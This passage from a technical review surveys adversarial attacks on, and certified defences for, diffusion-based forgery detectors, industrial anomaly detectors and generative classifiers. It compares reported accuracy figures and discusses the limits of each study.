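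According to Jiang and colleagues, these detectors are fragile because the errors they measure are small. The attack changed DIRE's error map by about 90% of its original magnitude, while the change to the image was barely visible. Much of what DIRE measures is numerical error from following a reversible path, as with the ODEED score for satellite images.

An attacker without access to the detector can build the attack on a substitute. When the substitute used a different method, and usually a different generator too, the target's average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the target usually put every image into the same category rather than guessing at random. Jiang and colleagues found similar behaviour on pure noise, which AEROBLADE always classified as real and a DIRE detector trained on one generator always classified as fake. A forger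 would get past a detector that defaults to "real", but would only cause false alarms on one that defaults to "fake".

Neither of the tested defences was reliable. Adding noise to the attacked images and removing it again left accuracy near 50% in most settings. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, to 62.8% for DIRE, 53.8% for AEROBLADE and 51.1% for LaRE² in the reported examples. This happens because passing a photograph through a generator removes the differences that the detector looks for.

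After adversarial training, DIRE's accuracy under attack was only 0% to 3.4%. LaRE² reached 90.3% on images from the generator FLUX, but only 23% to 39% on images from the other three generators. To save computation, the researchers trained DIRE on altered error maps instead of altered images, and sent no gradients through the diffusion network when training LaRE². Full adversarial training might have done better. The FLUX result is also weak evidence about reconstruction error, because LaRE²'s classifier could have relied on the image it receives alongside the error map.

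### A denoising detector for factory defects

*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* directly attacks a denoising novelty score. Its detector, AdvRAD, uses a diffusion model trained on pictures of normal products. It adds noise up to level 100 of 1,000, removes it in one step, and measures the error at four image sizes. The score is the largest deviation from the average error map of the normal training images.

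The noise should hide both the defect and the attacker's changes, so that the network rebuilds a normal product and the defect shows up as an error. This kind of detector can find a defect that reconstruction has erased because it compares the result with the original. If DiffPure erased the defect, the detector behind it would miss the defect because it receives only the purified image.

The researchers raised the scores of normal images and lowered those of defective ones, with $\epsilon$ set to 2 grey levels. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 categories of MVTec-AD. CFA compares an image's features, extracted by a pretrained network, with those of normal images. FastFlow fits a normalizing flow to such features. AnoDDPM is an earlier denoising detector that uses smoothly varying noise, and here it too uses one denoising step.

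| Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack |
|---|---|---|
| CFA | 0.992 | 0.002 |
| FastFlow | 0.985 | 0.023 |
| CFA after DiffPure, noise level 5 | 0.932 | 0.227 |
| CFA after DiffPure, noise level 100 | 0.787 | 0.532 |
| AnoDDPM | 0.832 | 0.353 |
| AdvRAD | 0.939 | 0.811 |

Light purification left much of the attack in place, and heavier purification removed the defects. AnoDDPM's result shows that denoising alone does not protect a novelty score. Giving AnoDDPM the same scoring rule as AdvRAD lowered its AUROC under attack further, to 0.231, so the rule does not explain AdvRAD's advantage. The type of noise may explain it, because smooth noise could leave an attacker's fine patterns intact.

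AdvRAD's figure of 0.811 probably overstates its robustness. On ViSA, a dataset with 12 kinds of product, the basic attack lowered AdvRAD's AUROC from 0.963 to 0.813, and averaging 20 gradients per step lowered it to 0.739. Compared with the basic attack, averaging lowered the AUROC from 0.724 to 0.512 on cashews and from 0.633 to 0.462 on candles.

The researchers also ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on four MVTec-AD categories. The basic attack had left an average of 0.969 on these four, well above the average for all 15, but the version of AutoAttack for randomized defences lowered the four-category average to 0.756. BPDA was weaker than the basic attack, leaving an average of 0.883 over all 15 categories.

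These attacks were reasonably adaptive, because they targeted the score that the detector uses, and computing the exact gradient takes little compute with a single denoising step. But 20 draws may be too few, and the paper does not report the number of steps in its basic attack. The score is also a maximum, so its gradient reflects only the spot with the highest error, while an attacker who wants to hide a large defect has to lower the error across all of it. An objective that lowers many high spots at once might work better. The results also combine attacks on normal and defective images, so they do not measure how often AdvRAD would miss a defect when only the defective images are attacked.

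The paper also derives a guarantee by randomized smoothing, which scores many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If a share $p$ of the copies, more than half, scores above the threshold, the verdict should hold for any change to the image shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The paper states this for the average score, but the argument supports it only for the median. A score of 1.1 on 90% of the copies and 0 on the rest exceeds a threshold of 1 nine times in ten, yet its average is 0.99.

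With $\sigma = 0.25$ and changes of length up to 0.2, the certified AUROC was 0.982 for grids, 0.667 for wood and 0.124 for bottles. Spread evenly over a colour image 256 pixels wide, a change of length 0.2 alters each value by about 0.1 grey levels, whereas the attacks in the table could change each value by 2.

### Labels from denoising error

A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image and asks the network to predict that noise once for each class label. It averages the weighted squared error over the noise levels to get a loss $L_y(x)$ for each class $y$, and the lowest loss wins. Since the negative loss approximates $\log p(x \mid y)$, equally common classes have the probabilities

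$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-L_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{-L_k(x)}}.$$

Chen and colleagues added a step before classification, called likelihood maximization, and named the combination the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). Likelihood maximization takes five gradient steps to lower the denoising loss without using a class label, and moves each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels. The table gives accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. SBGC is an earlier classifier that calculates likelihood by integrating along the diffusion process.

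| Classifier | No attack | Each value changed by up to 8 grey levels | Total length up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBGC | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| Likelihood maximization, then an ordinary network | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| RDC | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Best adversarially trained network at 8 grey levels | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |

SBGC's scores of zero show that modelling each class with a diffusion process does not guarantee robustness. At 8 grey levels, most of RDC's robustness seems to come from its preliminary step, which does nearly as well when placed in front of an ordinary network. RDC's lead over the adversarially trained network is about 24 images. Its advantage was clearer on attacks that shift pixels slightly instead of changing their values, where it scored 89.5% and standard adversarially trained networks scored about 5%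 or less.

In theory, the classifier could do much better. Chen and colleagues derive the ideal denoiser for a finite set of images, which outputs a weighted average of the images in the chosen class. The resulting classifier favours the class whose examples lie closest to the input, and it withstood every attack in their test. But the finite set included the test images. An attacked photograph normally stays closer to its own original than to any photograph of another class, so the perfect accuracy is unsurprising and gives little evidence of how the classifier would perform on images the model has never seen.

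RDC's 75.7% comes from AutoAttack with BPDA, which approximates gradients, because exact gradients through five steps of likelihood maximization needed too much memory. With one step, exact gradients gave 69.5% and BPDA 69.9%, which suggests that the approximation weakens the attack only slightly, but the difference could be larger over five steps.

Chen and colleagues tried one attack built around the preliminary step. It aimed for both a wrong label and a low denoising loss, with three different weights on the loss, but it left accuracy at 77.5%, slightly worse than the standard attack managed. RDC was much more robust when the loss was estimated from one random noise level per step instead of all of them. Chen and colleagues think the randomness helps the search escape poor local solutions, but it could also have made the attacker's task harder without removing the weakness. The defence's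 own designers created all of these attacks.

### Guarantees that do not depend on an attack

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) avoids the gradient problem by proving how far an image can move before its label changes. It first shows that a diffusion classifier's probabilities can change only at a limited rate as the image changes. The guaranteed distance averages only 0.156 and can never exceed 0.39 with this method.

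They got much further with randomized smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If the winning class receives at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other class at most $p_B$, no change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the label is safe up to a length of 0.58.

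This requires a classifier that works on noisy images. The best version denoises the noisy image once, adds more noise, and denoises again under each class label. It then picks the class whose reconstructions are closest to the first denoised image. It uses the same noisy samples for every class, so variation that affects all classes equally largely cancels.

| Dataset | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 | Length 0.75 |
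|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 54.4% | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% |

The last three columns give the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee. The last ImageNet figure comes from a noisier setting with 43.5% accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the classifier beats the previous best method by 4 to 6 percentage points, even though that method used extra training data.

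A better attack can lower the accuracy measured under attack, but it can't lower these guarantees, which hold apart from a small chance of error in estimating the votes. They do not confirm RDC's 75.7%, however, because a change of 8 grey levels to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 1.74, far beyond the certified range, and because the certified classifier omits likelihood maximization. The guarantees also take a lot of computation. By the paper's formula, certifying one CIFAR-10 image with the most accurate version takes 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and 10 classes, or 100 million network evaluations, although the paper gives the total as a billion.

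### Shortcuts and autoregressive classifiers

Generative classifiers can also cope better than discriminative ones with distribution shifts that no attacker caused. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested whether they rely less on features that merely correlate with a label in the training data. For example, few of the blond people in CelebA are men, so a hair-colour classifier may learn to use gender. A discriminative classifier can stop learning once such a feature predicts most labels, whereas a generative one has to model the whole input.

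Generative classifiers did best on all five benchmarks, using diffusion models for images and an autoregressive model for text. The text model reads a class marker before the passage and picks the class that gives the passage the highest probability. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, the generative classifier was 90.8% accurate, against 78.3% for the best discriminative method. On the hardest group in CelebA, its lead was only 69.4% to 68.9%. On ordinary test passages, the text classifier was about 11 points less accurate than a standard one.

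This kind of robustness may not extend to every generative classifier. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) describes one built from a visual autoregressive model, which turns an image into grids of discrete tokens and predicts each grid from the coarser ones. The classifier needs only one pass per class to compute a likelihood. On 100 ImageNet classes, an improved version used 89 times less computation than a diffusion classifier and came within one percentage point of its accuracy. But the researchers did not find the robustness to changes in the data that others had reported for diffusion classifiers.

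The tokens may be a weak point. When the researchers added slight random noise to an image's features, 69% of the tokens changed and the likelihood shifted noticeably, although the decoded image looked almost the same. Averaging the probabilities over a few noisy copies improved accuracy. Converting features to tokens also blocks gradients, so an attacker would need to approximate them with a method such as BPDA.

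### Inputs that belong to no class

A classifier that keeps the right label under a small change may still fail to reject an input that has no right label. An input can fit every class badly and still get a confident label, as in the example with two bell curves. Losses of 520 and 523 give the first class the same 95% probability as losses of 20 and 23, so a detector would have to use the size of the losses.

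A certificate has the same limitation. If the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a house number "truck" when $\sigma = 0.25$, the certificate guarantees that label for any change to the image up to a length of 0.58. Likelihood maximization could even harm a detector, for the reason Choi and colleagues gave against increasing an outlier's likelihood before classification.

The attacks and certificates for diffusion classifiers test only whether images from known classes keep their labels. The shortcut benchmarks also use inputs from known classes. The attack on AdvRAD does test whether the model rejects inputs, but those inputs are defective examples of products it knows, not unrelated images.

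None of these studies attacks diffusion likelihood as a novelty score, and none attacks DUO or the detector of Graham and colleagues, which combines many noise levels. An attack on the likelihood bound should be fairly easy to run. Each noise level needs only one pass through the network, so there is no long chain to differentiate, and the attacker can average the gradient over noise levels and noise draws. RDC's likelihood maximization is a short search of this kind, with changes limited to 8 grey levels. Running it on images of house numbers would show whether such changes can raise their likelihood to that of ordinary photographs, but Chen and colleagues designed it to help classify images from known classes.
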